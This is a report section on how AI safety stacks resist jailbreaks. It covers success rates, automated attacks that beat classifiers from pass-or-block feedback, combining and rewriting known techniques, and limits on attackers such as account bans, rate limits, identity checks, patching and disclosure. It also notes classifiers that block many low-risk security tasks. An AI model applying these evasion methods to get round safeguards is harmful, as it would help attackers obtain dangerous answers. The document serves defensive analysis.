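UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold over successive models, from minutes to several hours. That is a large increase, but several hours is still less than a working day for a specialist. The testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

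Companies have also concentrated their protection on certain topics. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, while less protected kinds of request can take about 10 minutes. A stack that is strong against questions about biological weapons can therefore still be weak against requests for abusive language.

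AISI later reported a fully automated attack that worked against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier. The attacker could see only whether each input was blocked. By AISI's account, people had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and had found one fully successful method. The automated attack shows that pass-or-block feedback can be enough to break a modern stack, which the theorems about efficient search could not establish because they do not cover neural networks.

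More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would need about 50 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. Requests differ in difficulty, so some would take fewer attempts and others many more. Each success here is a single harmful answer, which is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

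### Which layer does the refusing

Outside tests usually measure the whole stack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. The testers reach closed models through the developers' own services, with any filters those services apply, but run open models themselves without safety classifiers. A closed model's higher score could therefore come from its filters, its training or both.

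Error codes can sometimes show which layer refused a request. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on the same prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Among Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code. The researchers attributed these refusals to the service through which they accessed the models, not to the models' weights. This is consistent with a stack in which an outer classifier issues nearly all the refusals.

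When one layer blocks nearly everything, its refusals reveal little about the layers behind it, as also happened with the guard model in the seven-layer study. The model might have refused the same requests or answered them all. A developer can find out by sending the blocked requests to a test copy of the model with the classifier turned off.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A developer can lose far more from a single jailbreak than the attacker spends on it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it or Claude Mythos, the version Anthropic offers to trusted organisations without Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

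According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious activities than other public models did. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns.

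Anthropic says the updated classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop the next one. Anthropic also says it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so the classifiers block many low-risk security tasks that the company would rather allow.

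The dispute was partly about how bad the jailbreak was, which an attack success rate can't settle. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 that accounts for how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Publishing a technique therefore makes it more severe, even if it works no better.

### What attackers can afford

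Layers can be worth having even when a determined expert can beat them, because most attackers have limited money, time and accounts. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. Nearly three quarters of the participants never got past any safeguards, even though they had chosen to try and some of the models were weakly protected.

Building a weapon also takes many steps, and an attacker may need a good answer for each. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak makes them succeed together, which is why Anthropic and FAR.AI concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

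The argument against relying on the effort needed to find a jailbreak is that one person can find it and everyone else can copy it. If 1,000 people used a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find, the search would average less than two minutes per person. Successes in Gray Swan's contest were similarly concentrated, with the 1,179 people who broke a model doing so 157,308 times, an average of 133 times each.

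Searching for attacks is also getting easier. FAR.AI automated the combination of known techniques, and AISI automated a search against two of the strongest defences. Disguising a request may also degrade the model's answers less than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguises made Claude Opus 4's answers much worse, but FAR.AI cites later research in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable.

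An attacker can also avoid a strong stack by using another company's model. In July 2026, someone who failed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could have turned to Grok 4.5 for help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Adding a layer to the strongest stack helps stop that person only if the model it protects can do something the other model can't.

Extra safety layers stop attackers who must find their own jailbreak and will give up after a few hours, but they do little against attackers who can copy a working one. How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters as much as how long it took to find.

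### Restricting the search

Developers can also limit how attackers search without making any layer better at recognising harmful text. If an attacker learns from blocked attempts, the developer can count those attempts.

It took 198,000 attempts to produce one high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's production system. If Anthropic closed each account after 100 attempts, an attacker would need 1,980 accounts to make that many. If it limited each account to 100 attempts a day, an attacker with one account would need more than five years. Anthropic and OpenAI both list monitoring after the fact among their safeguards, but neither has published a test of how much harder account bans make an attack. The red-teaming figures don't measure this, because participants could continue after the classifiers blocked them.

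Bans can also hit harmless customers. A customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests to a system that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them would trigger about five blocks. A company that closed accounts after five blocks would lose some of its heaviest users, so it would also need to consider what share of an account's requests were blocked and how closely those requests resemble an attacker's search.

Limits on attempts help most when the chance of success per attempt is already low. At Gray Swan's rates for chemical weapons, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 13% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. A person with several accounts can get around such a limit, which is one reason to combine it with identity checks.

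Hiding which layer blocked a request removes the feedback that a stepwise attacker needs, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack, which had this feedback, worked far better against the whole pipeline than existing attacks did. But AISI's automated attack required feedback only on whether an input was blocked. A company can't easily hide that, because an attacker can tell a refusal from a useful answer.

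Identity checks make a closed account harder to replace. They can also reduce false alarms, because the same security task may be legitimate for a hospital's own staff and criminal for a stranger. Anthropic says it will block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it can trust. The suspension in June showed how little the company could verify at the time. Companies already restrict some models to selected partners, but they have not published how many attackers this keeps out or how often someone misuses a trusted account.

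Fast patching shortens the time in which others can copy a jailbreak. FAR.AI rewrote most of the public techniques it tested because it expected that companies had blocked the exact prompts in circulation. Hundreds of combinations of the rewritten techniques still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so blocking a particular prompt often leaves the underlying weakness in place. FAR.AI recommends turning each discovered jailbreak into a general template and testing future versions against it.

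*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once someone reports it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers.

During the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Better classifiers would not have fixed the error, and neither would another layer that relied on the same faulty code to stop the answer.
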